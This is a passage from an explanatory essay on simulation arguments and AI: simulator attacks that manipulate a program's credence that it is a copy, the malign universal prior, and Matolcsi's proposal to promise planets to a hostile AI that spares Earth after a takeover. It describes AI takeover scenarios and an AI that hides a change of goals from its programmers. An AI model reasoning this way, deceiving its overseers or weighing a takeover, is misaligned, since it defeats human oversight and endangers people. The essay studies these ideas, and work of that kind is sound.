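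A is only trying to predict what its "human" would do, and the message contains no threat. A real human would delete the message, but the program standing in for the human would run P. A therefore runs P with a probability equal to its credence that it is a copy. If A runs P, it creates *N* copies, which makes it more likely that A was a copy all along.

Let ε be the chance that an attack has already happened and *p* the chance that A runs P. The chance that the copies exist is then *q* = ε + *p* − ε*p*. There is one A outside the simulations, and the expected number inside is *qN*. If A weighs these numbers as a thirder would, its credence that it is a copy is

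*p* = *qN* / (*qN* + 1)

Since *q* depends on *p*, A has to find a self-consistent value of *p*. Suppose *N* is a million and ε is one in a trillion. A might start by assuming it will ignore the message, and then keep recalculating.

| Chance of running P that A assumes | Expected number of copies | Credence in being a copy that results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.000001 | about 1 | about 0.5 |
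| 0.5 | about 500,000 | 0.999998 |
| 0.999998 | about 999,998 | 0.999999 |

A settles at 0.999999 and runs P. It began with a one-in-a-trillion suspicion, and nearly all the copies it expects are ones it will create itself. If ε were exactly zero, there would be two consistent answers. A would be right to ignore the message if it were certain to do so, and right to run P if it were almost certain to do so.

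Arbital also considers a calculation like double halfing, in which A's credence is *q* times *N*/(*N* + 1). The consistent answer is then ε*N*/(1 + ε*N*), which is about one in a million on the same figures. The attacker would need a trillion copies to reach 50% and about a hundred trillion to reach 99%. Arbital says that *N* > 1/ε is enough to cause trouble under both calculations, but far fewer copies would be enough under the first. With ten copies and a tiny ε, A would still settle at about 0.9.

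One proposed remedy is to train A alongside many copies on other machines and then delete the copies, so that A learns to expect to be on the "real" computer. An attacker could defeat this by simulating the whole training process. Another proposed remedy is a watchdog program that consults a human about any action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being a critical failure. A million copies would lower A's credence that it is outside a simulation to about that limit, and ten million would push it well below it.

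According to Arbital, the problem is probably not fatal to AI systems of this kind. It should also appear in fairly weak systems, so engineers would see it long before it could cause a catastrophe. The most promising remedy on the list is to understand A's reasoning well enough to build a system that knows it may have copies and still imitates the human.

### Manipulating the universal prior

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that weighting hypotheses by simplicity creates a different weakness, even though it seems to protect against people who can easily make copies. His *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) discussed how attempts to specify a person by simplicity might go wrong if someone with far greater resources were simulating that person. He set out the full argument about the universal prior in 2016.

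The argument concerns a predictor that favours the shortest programs that fit its data. It goes as follows:

1. A short program can generate a whole universe. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few fixed rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, and the patterns can become very complex.
2. Intelligent beings evolve in some of these universes and spread. The program doesn't have to describe them, because the universe's laws produce them.
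3. The program also needs an output channel, which is a rule for reading data from some part of the universe. Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives the example of one cell sampled at a fixed frequency.
4. The inhabitants notice that their laws are simple and realise that anyone who uses the universal prior will give their universe some weight. They look for the places that a simple output channel would read.
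5. They choose a predictor in another universe whose answers matter, and write a copy of its observations in those places. As long as the copy is accurate, their program continues to fit the predictor's data.
6. When an important decision arises, they write something false. The predictor expects the false outcome, and the people who rely on it act accordingly.

The manipulators succeed only if the predictor gives their program more weight than the honest one, which describes the predictor's own universe and specifies where in it the data comes from. Invented numbers can illustrate this comparison.

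| What the program must specify | Honest program | Manipulators' program |
|---|---|---|
| The laws and starting state of a universe | 200 bits | 150 bits |
| An output channel that the inhabitants control | none | 30 bits |
| Inhabitants who attempt this (one civilisation in 1,000) | none | 10 bits |
| This predictor's data, out of all the possible data | 300 bits | 280 bits |
| Total | 500 bits | 470 bits |

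The manipulators save bits in the fourth row because they copy only predictors that influence important decisions, while the honest program has to distinguish the predictor's camera from every other place in the universe, including the insides of stars. The manipulators' program is 30 bits shorter overall, so the predictor gives it about a billion times as much weight. But if choosing the right predictor took the manipulators 320 bits instead of 280, the honest program would get about a thousand times as much weight as theirs.

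Nobody knows the real figures, and they depend partly on the programming language used to measure program length. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) says that the question of which language to choose has no answer in sight. Changing the language changes the length of the shortest program only by a constant, but that constant could easily exceed 30 bits.

The manipulators also can't keep lying for long. Whenever the predictor predicts wrongly and then sees the truth, it discards the programs that misled it, which must have had at least half the total weight. If the manipulators start with odds of a billion to one in their favor, the predictor can make about thirty such mistakes before the honest program dominates.

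Thirty well-chosen lies might still do great damage, and some would never be discovered. Suppose the predictor falsely predicts that a war would end in disaster, and its users decide not to fight. They never see how the war would have gone, so the manipulators' program loses no weight.

### Whether the manipulators could succeed

Cohen and Hutter object in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that the beings in this story are unnecessary. If the manipulators choose their target from a class of important and exploitable predictors, another program could choose from the same class directly, without simulating a universe of beings who do it. In the table, that program would replace the manipulators' first three rows, which total 190 bits, with a definition of "important and exploitable". It would be shorter if the definition took fewer than 190 bits.

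I don't think we should expect certainty here, because human values and institutions are hard to define briefly, while laws as simple as those of the Game of Life might produce beings who can recognise importance for themselves. Even so, Cohen and Hutter have identified a difficulty that the argument has to overcome. They also point out that the beings would have to not care how many resources the scheme used or that they could never check whether it worked.

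Michael Cohen had earlier argued with Christiano about whether the inhabitants could find the output channel at all. In *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021), he imagines a simple computer with 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That allows 3⁸⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁸. The output has no effect inside the universe, so the inhabitants can't learn which combination is correct, however intelligent they are. He thinks sensible beings in this position would have little reason to try.

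Christiano answers that they don't need to know, because they could write the same data in many places at once, such as the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter or the most energetic collisions in their universe. Only a tiny fraction of output rules would read any of these, but he thinks an even smaller fraction would read a particular camera on Earth. A civilisation that cared only slightly about the project could pursue it with a probability of 1%, which would add only about seven bits to the length of its program.

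Christiano seems right that ignorance about the output channel also counts against the honest program, since nobody designed the camera to be easy to read from outside the universe. But that doesn't show that the manipulators' program is shorter than the honest one, and it also has to be shorter than Cohen and Hutter's alternative.

Another objection is that no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly. In *Am I confused about the "malign" universal prior argument?*, nostalgebraist points out that beings inside a program therefore can't use the prior or simulate anyone who does, and asks how they could search for its users. Another participant replies that the beings only need a more efficient way to make the same predictions. This is possible, since programs that solve the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. But any real predictor would use an approximation of the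 prior, so the argument would have to hold for that approximation.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses a version of the argument in which the manipulators, in a universe Wyeth calls Adversaria, simulate the predictor's whole universe, Predictoria. Wyeth quotes a calculation by Wei Dai, which assumes that both universes have the same laws of physics and that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria. Each simulation takes about as many bits to locate as the real Predictoria, so together the simulations have far more weight than the real one.

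The earlier calculation for the universal prior assumed that each extra copy made any one copy harder to pick out, so extra copies added no weight. But Wei Dai's program points to a place in a universe, and pointing to one place need not take more bits because other places contain copies. If we count this way, more computing power can increase a simulation's weight under the universal prior too.

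An uneventful past would not rule out Adversaria either. After interfering with a simulation, it could stop that simulation and use the same computers to start another from a history in which nothing strange had happened. Wyeth replies that the moments when Adversaria might interfere have to be simple to specify, and such moments become rarer over time. Predictoria should therefore eventually stop fearing interference, though this could take many years.

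Wyeth doubts that anyone could manipulate the universal prior in practice. Adversaria would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care about events in universes they can never visit. They might also need to coordinate with rivals who wanted Predictoria to believe something else.

### The Oracle and the alien demands

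Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, gives a simpler version of this argument. He imagines that humanity has built an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that honestly predicts what people will observe. An alien civilisation demands territory. Before deciding whether to fight or give in, people ask the Oracle how likely humanity's President would be to approve of each choice ten years later.

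The Oracle first works out that humanity would probably win the war and that the demands are unjust. Then it considers whether it is in a simulation. Using little compute, someone could simulate a single Oracle making an important prediction, along with just the observations it receives. There might be millions of these simulations for every real Oracle.

The Oracle concludes that anyone running such simulations wants to influence the predictions of real Oracles. It estimates what simulators value and finds that more civilisations share the aliens' values than humanity's. It therefore expects simulators to show it a disapproving President if it recommends war and an approving one if it recommends surrender. So it predicts that surrender will win the President's approval, and humanity gives up the territory.

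A farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens protests that nobody would bother to simulate his life in detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good point if he existed, but it thinks he is only a sentence in its own simulation.

Matolcsi thinks the larger mistake was to ask the Oracle only for probabilities, when the importance of the decision also mattered. Suppose there are a million simulated Oracles for every real one. In base reality, there is a 90% chance that the President would approve of war and a 20% chance that he would approve of surrender. In the simulations, he always disapproves of war and approves of surrender. The Oracle should then predict about a one in a million chance of approval for war and almost 100% for surrender.

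Suppose the real decision matters a trillion times as much as what happens in one short simulation. The chance of being real is about one in a million, so war's advantage in base reality is worth 10⁻⁶ × 10¹² × 0.7, or 700,000 units. Surrender's advantage in the simulations is worth about one unit. Someone who weighed the outcomes this way would choose war while still believing she was almost certainly simulated.

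Matolcsi applies this to himself. While writing the post alone in a small room, he thought he was probably in a short simulation of someone thinking about simulations, and that a message thanking him for his work might appear in the sky when he finished. But he would have refused a $100 bet that the message would appear, because the winnings would be worthless to him if the simulation was about to end. So he bets and acts almost as though he lives in base reality.

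He sees the argument about the universal prior as a special case of the Oracle's reasoning. Simulators can gain influence by running many simulations, or by placing even one where a short program will find it. Either way, he says, they can manipulate probabilities in a way that they can't manipulate expected values. An agent in a tiny simulation has little reason to care what happens there. If the simulators put her in a large one or promise her something valuable in the outer world, they are offering a fair deal, and she should let it influence her.

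### When the simulator threatens

Matolcsi's defence works well against simulators who only control what the Oracle sees. It works less well against one who can threaten serious harm.

Dr. Evil's test for surrendering compared the total harm the copies would avoid with the loss to the original. The same test applies to rewards. Suppose giving in would leave base reality a trillion units worse off, and the simulator runs a million copies. To make giving in worthwhile, the simulator has to offer each copy a reward, or threaten it with a harm, of more than a million units.

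| | Simulator promises a reward | Simulator threatens harm |
|---|---|---|
| What the copies receive if everyone gives in | More than a trillion units in total | Nothing |
| What base reality loses | A trillion units | A trillion units |
| What the simulator pays besides the cost of the simulations | The rewards | Nothing |

The promise might be a fair deal, because the copies gain more than base reality loses, but the threat leaves everyone except the simulator worse off. Both succeed against an agent that maximises expected value, because the agent makes the same calculation in each case. The threat takes fewer resources, since the simulator never has to carry it out.

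The small size of a simulation still offers some protection. A simulator who can harm only one Oracle for a few minutes may be unable to threaten a million units of harm, so an impartial agent could ignore the threat, although a selfish one might not. Matolcsi admits that his approach has no good answer for someone who cares only about "this me" and not about the other copies. But a simulator with vast resources could threaten enough harm to move an impartial agent too.

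A commenter on Matolcsi's post said that agents who took such reasoning seriously would die immediately, because a mugger could keep making demands until they had nothing left. The commenter also thought that, without evidence, no demand was more likely than its opposite. Matolcsi replied that simulators with different aims might still all want humanity to hand power to an AI that would work out what simulators value on average and pursue it. He would rather bargain with them for a reasonable share than give up everything.

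The cancelling argument might not remove the demand described in this reply. But the reply assumes that a superintelligence could learn what simulators tend to value, which another commenter doubted. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to want more computing power, so running simulations reveals very little about an agent's goal.

An agent might even create a threat just by imagining someone who would make it. *Distant SIs*, a short page about AI systems that think about remote superintelligences, describes an AI that models a superintelligence whose only aim is to make paperclips. The AI concludes that this superintelligence will do something terrible unless the AI adopts the same aim and hides the change from its programmers. *Distant SIs* recommends building early AI systems that don't think about distant civilisations at all. In the comments, Christiano found the concern unconvincing.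 Yudkowsky thought it mattered for an AI whose design kept it from using most of its great computing power, because a hostile mind that the AI simulated would not share that restraint.

The Oracle can't adopt a policy of refusing threats, because it only predicts what people will see. The people who use it would have to decide which of its predictions to act on.

### What exploitation costs under each rule

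An agent can choose among several defences, and each leaves her open to different people.

| Rule | Who can exploit it | What they must spend |
|---|---|---|
| Counting copies | Anyone who can run copies that she can't distinguish from herself | Computing power in proportion to the number of copies |
| Weighting by simplicity | Beings whose universe, and place within it, a short program can describe | The effort to find a simple output channel and imitate her data, plus the weight they lose with each lie that she discovers |
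| Leverage penalty | Someone who threatens each copy with harm that depends on its own choice | The same as for counting copies |
| Refusal as a policy | Committed punishers, and people who can disguise threats as offers | The cost of punishing her when she refuses |

Suppose a threatener wants to multiply the odds that an agent assigns to his threat by a thousand. If the agent sets her odds by counting copies of herself, he needs a thousand times as many copies. If she weights hypotheses by simplicity, he needs a hypothesis whose description is about ten bits shorter. If she applies a leverage penalty to a threat against strangers, naming more victims doesn't help him, and he needs evidence a thousand times as strong. If she has firmly decided to refuse, he gains nothing by raising her credence.

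The ten bits are cheap only for someone who can find them. A stranger can easily name a larger number, but he can't change the laws of his universe to make them simpler. He might try to make his simulation easier to locate by placing it near something conspicuous. Matolcsi reports a friend's joke that when humanity made the hottest object in the known universe, this benefited our souls, because our experiences became easier to point to. (A commenter replied that the hottest objects are still astronomical.)

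Combining the rules helps, because a threatener then has to defeat more than one of them. An agent could apply a leverage penalty to threats against strangers and adopt a policy of refusing threats against her own copies. She would still be vulnerable to a committed punisher who really had made the copies.

### A false belief or an unwise act

Others can profit by changing what a copy-counter believes, but this does not show that the belief is mistaken. Suppose the Philosophy Defense Force really does build a million copies of Dr. Evil, and he and all the copies guess that they are copies. A million of them are right and only the original is wrong. The Force has changed Dr. Evil's credence by changing the world, just as a burglar who cuts the power makes the householder believe, correctly, that the lights are off.

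The inference is stronger when someone changes a belief without changing the facts behind it. Suppose an agent gives every mugger's story a 1% chance of being true. If she later learns the truth about 10,000 of these stories, she should expect about 100 to be true. If all of them are false, she has good evidence that 1% was too high and that she underestimated how easily people could invent such stories. Her losses come from a mistake about probability, which she should correct.

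Wyeth originally thought the argument about the universal prior was like the case of the real copies. He reasoned that if the prior was a sound guide to the truth and gave simulators substantial weight, then we should too, and the simulators wouldn't be attacking anything. He changed his mind because the universal prior doesn't account for the predictor being a physical part of the universe it is predicting. We know that any predictor in our universe has to run on something in it. A predictor that ignores this will assign a low probability to its data coming from a machine on an inhabited planet, and may use Adversaria to explain why it does. If that is how the manipulators get their influence, they are exploiting an error in the predictor's beliefs.

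Program A is harder to classify. If it runs P, its belief that it is probably a copy may well be accurate, because it has helped to create a million copies. If it had been certain to ignore the message, the belief that it was probably not a copy would have been equally consistent. The objection to running P is therefore that A had a better option, not that its belief is false. A could have made sure that almost nobody in its position was a copy.

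In the comments on Wyeth's post, one participant suggested that refusing to give in might also solve the problem of the universal prior. If the manipulators simulate an agent only because she would give in, she should refuse, since they would then have no reason to simulate her. Another replied that she needs beliefs before she can choose, and that a manipulated belief feels to her like any other belief about the world. She can't simply dismiss it as planted, because the idea that someone planted it is also one of her beliefs.

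If an agent knows that manipulators respond to incentives, refusing to give in may keep them away even though her other beliefs are unreliable. But she has to learn this somehow, and a manipulator who can influence her beliefs has good reason to persuade her that he will punish refusal even when he gains nothing by it.

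## Pledges to simulate a hostile AI

Some people who fear that an AI will one day take over the world and kill everyone hope to use simulator threats to prevent those deaths. They propose promising now that, if humanity survives, it will simulate such AIs and reward the ones that spare the people around them. An AI that seemed to have taken over the world would then have to consider whether it was in one of those simulations. Matolcsi set out the most detailed proposal in September 2024, and most of the positions in the wider debate appear in the comments on his post.

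Unlike a capricious owner, the owner in these proposals announces in advance what she wants and what she will do about it. The AI therefore mainly has to decide whether she exists and whether she will keep her word.

### From shutdown to payment

Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 post by Rolf Nelson on the SL4 message board. Nelson's rogue AI wanted to complete a certain computation, and the people who simulated it could stop the simulation if it misbehaved. That threat would matter to such an AI, because a computation that finishes inside a simulation has still finished. It would matter much less to an AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, because simulated paperclips aren't real ones and it would lose nothing it valued when the simulation stopped.

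Bostrom called a similar idea "anthropic capture" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Habdank explains in *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), Bostrom had in mind an AI with modest, easily satisfied goals. If such an AI thinks it may well be in a simulation, it may behave in ways it expects its simulators to reward.

In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) compares an AI's belief that it may be in a simulation to an off-switch that the AI can't stop anyone from pressing, and explains why modest goals matter. Suppose an AI is 99% confident that it is in a simulation, and that its simulators will give it ten real planets if it leaves the universe alone. If it values each extra planet as much as the last, and the universe contains 10²² of them, seizing the universe is worth 10²⁰ planets on average and holding back is worth 9.9. But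 if it wants only ten planets, it has a 1% chance of getting them by seizing the universe and a 99% chance by holding back.

### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi's plan could work on the first of these AIs too, because it requires so little. If humanity builds a safe superintelligence and spreads through space, it will run many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations only have to fool a young AI that is just clever enough to take over. If necessary, humanity could use physical planets surrounded by fake stars.

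After taking over, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave people alone. It must also alter its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, it can expect at most a server to run on.

Let *s* be the AI's credence that it is in one of these simulations, and suppose for now that the only alternative is base reality. Sparing the Earth costs it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if its world is a simulation. An AI that values planets linearly should therefore spare the Earth if

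10*s* > 1 − *s*

which means that *s* must be greater than 1/11, or about 9%. If the reward were *k* planets instead of ten, *s* would have to be greater than 1/(*k* + 1).

How easily humanity can raise *s* depends on the AI's rule for self-locating belief. Suppose the AI thinks that civilisations like ours had a 5% chance of building a safe superintelligence, and that each one that succeeded would run 1,000 simulations. A thirder would put *s* at about 98%. A double halfer would put it at about 5% however many simulations there were. It would therefore refuse an offer of 10 planets but accept an offer of 20.

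The plan is meant to save the people still alive after a takeover, and Matolcsi doesn't claim that it would make the takeover itself safe. The simulators would reduce the reward for each person the AI killed, but winning the race to take over could be worth far more. With 10²² planets at stake, raising its chance of success in base reality by one in a billion would be worth ten trillion planets. Even an AI that was 99.9% sure it was in a simulation would see an expected gain of ten billion planets, so a promise of ten wouldn't stop it from using weapons of mass destruction if they helped.

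### Whether a promise is evidence

Matolcsi says he wrote the post mainly to give a future AI evidence. If the AI reads that some humans sincerely want to carry out the plan, it should think it more likely that a successful civilisation would do so. The evidence has to be indirect because, if the AI has taken over our world, the people who made the promise here will never be able to keep it. The AI has to infer from them what luckier people elsewhere would do.

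Wei Dai's doubt that anyone today could bind the people who would have to give the AI its planets also applies here. He thought the argument is much weaker without a binding commitment, because the AI doesn't know what those people will decide. Another commenter answered that an AI in this position would put the chance of getting the planets at one half and still accept. An even chance of ten planets is worth five, which raises the threshold for *s* from 1/11 to 1/6.

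The promise may not justify much confidence, because people who want an AI to spare them have a motive to promise it planets whether or not anyone will ever hand them over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI initially expects one successful civilisation in ten to hand over the planets. If 90% of those that would do so had published such promises, and so had 60% of those that wouldn't, reading one should raise the AI's credence that the planets would be handed over from 10% to about 14%. The expected value of the ten planets is then about 1.4 planets, and *s* has to be above about 41%.

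Matolcsi recognized that people might break the promise, because giving up ten planets would no longer look like a good deal once he and his friends were safe and a million years had passed. He still expected to keep his word, because he would be giving up so little. He thought that if the child in Wei Dai's comparison had solemnly vowed to spend only a hundred-millionth of his adult wealth, the adult would usually do it. Wei Dai doubted that the comparison held. People today benefit less from each extra dollar, but future utilitarians might find as much use for their last planet as for their first, so giving up a hundred-millionth of their resources would be a real sacrifice.

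Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, advised Matolcsi to promise only that he would think carefully about the plan when the time came. Matolcsi worried that his future self, no longer in danger, would conclude on reflection that he was a total utilitarian. He instead suggested promising to go ahead if the costs and benefits still looked roughly as they had in 2024 and there were no serious new drawbacks.

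The plan needs only a few supporters. If eight billion people each owned an equal share of the reachable universe, 80 of them would together own a hundred-millionth of it, which Matolcsi thinks is about the right scale for the payment. It seems reasonable for an AI to expect that somebody would pay, mostly because so few people would be enough, though the written promise also adds a little.

### Why the number of simulations may not matter

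Nate Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, argued in an earlier post that simulations would not persuade an AI to spare us. In his replies to Matolcsi, he distinguished two kinds of AI.

The first kind cares about what exists in the world, such as the number of paperclips, and not just about what it perceives. It can look for the policy that would produce the most paperclips across all of reality, counting both the worlds where AIs take over and the worlds where humans survive and run simulations. It doesn't need to work out which world it is probably in. Running more simulations doesn't change this calculation unless it increases the total reward.

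In his example, humans survive in one world in a billion and simulate the AI a trillion times there. If the AI counted copies, it would put the odds that it was in a simulation at 1,000 to 1. But it should refuse if the humans ask it to give up the universe, because it would lose nearly everything in almost every world and gain at most everything in one world in a billion.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that Matolcsi was asking for only one planet, and Soares admitted that he had misread the plan. The survivors in Soares's example would then have to hand over about a billion planets in total. Ten planets for each of a trillion simulations would be 10,000 times that many. Soares's point about the number of simulations still holds, because the survivors could run one simulation and make one enormous transfer instead.

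Matolcsi accepted this for an AI that maximises expected value. But he thought the first AI to take over might not reason so well, and that spreading the reward over many simulations would also influence an AI that counted copies. This would require few extra resources, since the planets would take far more than the simulations.

### Whether the survivors could pay

Let *w* be the share of worlds in which humanity survives, *T* the total payment there, and *c* what sparing people costs the AI in each of the other worlds. An AI that cares about the total should accept if

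*wT* > (1 − *w*)*c*

Matolcsi's plan sets *c* at one planet, but the real loss may come from delay, because the fastest way to start colonising space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would kill everyone on it. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that about one five-billionth of the reachable universe becomes permanently unreachable each year. Allowing for aliens who might claim territory first, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose at most a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe.

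| Share of worlds in which humanity survives | Payment to offset one planet | Payment to offset a hundred-millionth of the universe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 4 planets | 1 part in 25 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 planets | 1 part in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | about a million planets | 1% |
| 1 in 10 billion | about 10 billion planets | 100 universes |

If the survivors are fairly common, they can compensate the AI for either one planet or a year's delay. If they are as rare as in the last row, they can compensate it for the planet but not for the delay.

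Soares thought they might be much rarer than that. He relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. A person who gives humanity a 20% chance of survival may think there is a 20% chance that it survives in nearly all branches, rather than that it survives in 20% of them. Otherwise, survival might require so many lucky quantum events that humanity makes it in fewer than one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²². Soares said the survivors then couldn't buy a single star for those in the other branches, even if they gave up everything.

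He thought the number of survivors depended on how recently their history had split from ours. People in branches that split off in the last few years before a takeover would see us as practically themselves, but hardly any of those branches would survive. More of the branches that split off generations ago would survive, but their people would have a huge number of doomed civilisations to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

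Greenblatt and Matolcsi thought 2⁻⁷⁵ was far too low. Greenblatt used Soares as an example. He supposed that the chance of a takeover would be higher by one in ten billion if Soares had never existed, and that a single quantum event 35 years ago could have decided whether someone like him was born. That event would then change the outcome in at least one branch in ten billion, far more than one in 2⁷⁵. Even weather ten years ago that spared Soares a cold, and so gave him an extra week of work, might change the outcome in one branch in ten trillion.

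Soares agreed that 75 quantum events would be plenty if they happened 50 years ago, since they could change who was born. He guessed that they would be too few to save a doomed world today, but said he hadn't thought about this in detail. Greenblatt's argument seems to rule out 2⁻⁷⁵ for branches that split off decades ago. But as he acknowledged, one surviving branch in ten billion would still make the deal difficult.

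The survivors might not have to be human. Greenblatt suggested that many alien civilisations could insure one another before any of them knew whether it would keep control of its AI. Suppose three civilisations each have a 50% chance of losing control, and each agrees to spend a thousandth of its future resources on rescuing the others. If their chances are independent, each civilisation's chance of survival rises from 50% to 87.5%, which is the chance that at least one of them keeps control. If they all succeed or fail together because the problem is equally hard for everyone, the insurance is worthless.

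Soares thought failures were likely to be correlated. He also thought competent civilisations would refuse to share insurance with us, just as people wouldn't share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already had a large tumour. Greenblatt answered that everyone might have signed up at age ten, before anyone started smoking. Whether that should matter now depends on whether an agent should keep to a policy that has become worse, which is an old disagreement.

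### What Soares conceded

Soares also objected that the survivors wouldn't know which civilisations had really died. They could imagine an astronomical number of civilisations that might have built a hostile AI, so nearly all of their rewards would go to AIs that had never existed outside a simulation.

Matolcsi offered Soares a bet on the dispute, to be decided by a panel of judges. While they were working out the terms, Soares conceded that this objection was wrong. A real AI can't tell whether it is one of the AIs that the survivors imagined. If the simulated AIs don't differ from the real ones in any way the AIs could predict, they all do better by accepting, because AIs with goals like theirs end up controlling more of reality.

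The same reasoning helps with the variety of goals an AI might have. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely kinds of AI, each with a different goal, and each surviving civilisation picks one kind at random to reward. Each kind then takes over in a thousandth of the lost worlds and is rewarded in a thousandth of the surviving ones. The two fractions cancel, so the reward needed is the same as if there were only one kind.

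Soares didn't concede that we should expect a good outcome. The aliens might have their own reasons for wanting us, so he expected whatever future we got to be "weird rather than nice". He also thought the simulations were unnecessarily complicated, since aliens living near a real AI could introduce themselves and buy its prisoners. An alien who would have given a simulated AI two stars for sparing people could instead give a real AI one star for the people and then a second star. Matolcsi still wanted to run simulations, because an AI that found no friendly aliens nearby might otherwise conclude that nobody would pay.

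### An offer or a threat

Soares's second kind of AI cares about its own experiences and weights each one by how many of its copies are having it. Making a million simulated copies does change what this AI should expect. But Soares said that the plan then becomes a threat, and a sensible AI ignores threats. He thought that if the plan relied on the AI being foolish in exactly the right way, making it so would be about as hard as making it safe.

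Matolcsi answered that he was making an offer. He objected to torturing AIs or otherwise working against their goals, and he wanted every AI he created to be glad to exist.

He seems to be right if the AI only wants planets. If it refuses, it has the same planets it would have had if nobody had simulated it, so the plan is an offer by the earlier test.

The answer is less clear for an AI that only wants to survive. Matolcsi would ask more of this AI because it has little use for the universe. He would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a new AI that shared human values, give it a 50% chance if it only spared the Earth, and give it at most a 25% chance if it harmed people unnecessarily. Suppose the AI is 90% confident that it is in a simulation and would certainly survive in base reality. Its overall chance of survival is then 100% if it hands over power, 55% if it only spares the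 Earth, and at most 32.5% if it harms people unnecessarily.

Matolcsi gave simulated AIs that refuse a 25% chance of survival partly to keep an AI from regarding the plan as a threat. Whether he succeeded depends on what the AI cares about. Without the simulations, it would have been certain to survive, so if it cares about its own chances, he has made it much worse off and is threatening it. But if it cares about how many copies of itself survive, he has made it better off. There would be nine simulated AIs for every real one, and even if they all refused, an average of 3.25 of the ten would survive instead of one.

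### Rival simulations

Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, observed that "two can play this game". An AI that has taken over could run simulations too, in which young AIs do as they please and nobody punishes them. Let *p* be humanity's chance of winning and *N* the number of simulations it would run. To keep its younger self's credence in a human simulator down to about *p*′, the AI needs roughly

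*N* × *p*/*p*′

simulations. Suppose humanity has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning and would run a million. The AI can bring the credence down to 1% with only 100,000, because it is so much more likely to be in a position to run them.

If nobody hands out real planets in the rival simulations, the AI should still spare the Earth, even though its 1% credence that it is in a human simulation is well below the threshold of 1/11. That threshold applies only if a young AI must be either in a human simulation or in base reality. Its credences would now be about 1% in a human simulation, 99% in a rival one and 0.001% in base reality. Its choice in a rival simulation wouldn't affect how many planets it gets. Sparing the Earth therefore gains it ten planets with a probability of 1% and loses it one with a probability of 0.001%.

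To change this, the older AI would have to reward copies of itself for refusing, giving each copy more than a tenth of a planet, or more than 10,000 planets altogether, to avoid losing one. Matolcsi answered Bushnaq along these lines, saying that running the simulations takes few resources, but the AI also has to outbid humanity, and some humans would give up much more than one planet to save the Earth. If the AI loses nothing by giving planets to copies that share its goals, then a copy that cares about the total gains nothing by receiving them, and has no reason to refuse for their sake.

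Rival simulations are a greater danger when the AI only wants to survive, because it can keep its copies running with few resources. It might conquer the universe, simulate its own early history many times and keep every copy running forever. Matolcsi didn't know how to reason about this strategy, but he thought it might stop an AI from handing over power, though not from sparing the Earth, which would take almost none of such an AI's resources.

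Bushnaq himself doubted that this arms race would happen. He thought an AI with a good decision theory would consider only the total number of paperclips, so humanity's bargaining power would depend on its chance of winning. He compared this to two people dividing a pie that one of them would almost certainly win in a fight. The weaker one can expect only a small slice, and humanity's slice might be enough for another year on Earth rather than another billion. Greenblatt thought a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources should be enough to keep people alive, which agrees with the loss from delay in the table.

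Humans and the AI may also have competitors. One commenter imagined that the ancient relatives of crocodiles had a 20% chance of producing a civilisation with superintelligence, and humans a one in 10,000 chance. An AI that tried to please its likeliest simulators would care 2,000 times as much about the reptiles' wishes as about ours. Matolcsi thinks that anyone simulating Earth just before it builds powerful AI is much more likely to be a successful humanity than anyone else. That may be true of simulators who care about our history, but his Oracle gave its answer to the aliens by guessing what simulators want, and its guess went against humanity.

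### Refusing to become more certain

An AI that spares the Earth because it may be in a simulation could change its mind later. Casper warns that if no simulator ever appears to intervene, the AI should gradually become more confident that there isn't one. Suppose it starts with a 50% credence that it is in a simulation, and thinks any simulators have a 10% chance of revealing themselves each year. After 22 years with no sign of them, its credence falls just below 1/11, and a reward of ten planets no longer gives it a reason to spare anyone.

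This is why Matolcsi requires the AI to alter its own code at the start, so that it cannot harm people however confident it later becomes. He also forbids it to look for evidence about whether it is in a simulation until it has made this change.

The rule gives the AI a reason to remain uncertain. A rational agent normally has nothing to lose by gathering information if doing so has no other effects, since she can always ignore what she learns. But if the AI is in a simulation, the simulators see it testing. By running a perfect test, the AI saves one planet if its world is real but gives up ten if it is simulated, so it should refuse to test whenever its credence in being in a simulation is above 1/11.

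The AI also has some reason to distrust its existing evidence. Matolcsi suggests that simulators could interfere with an AI's thinking so that it wrongly concluded that humans had almost no chance of building a safe AI. Suppose they do this to half of all simulated AIs, and 60% of real ones reach the same conclusion by sound reasoning. An AI that initially gave a 50% chance to being in a simulation should lower that only to about 45% after reaching this conclusion. Matolcsi isn't sure that tampering with a mind in this way would be ethical.

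An updateless AI could go further and keep sparing people even after finding overwhelming evidence that its world was real, because sparing them looked like the best policy before it saw that evidence. It could do this without believing anything false, since it would accept the evidence but not act on it.

None of these reasons supports ignoring evidence altogether. An AI that never became less confident that it was being tested would be easy to exploit, because anyone could claim to be the examiner and tell it how to pass. Matolcsi also notes that some people who are very good at politics and deception would never change their plans because of an argument about simulations, and a shrewd AI might be the same.

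### Simulation Theology

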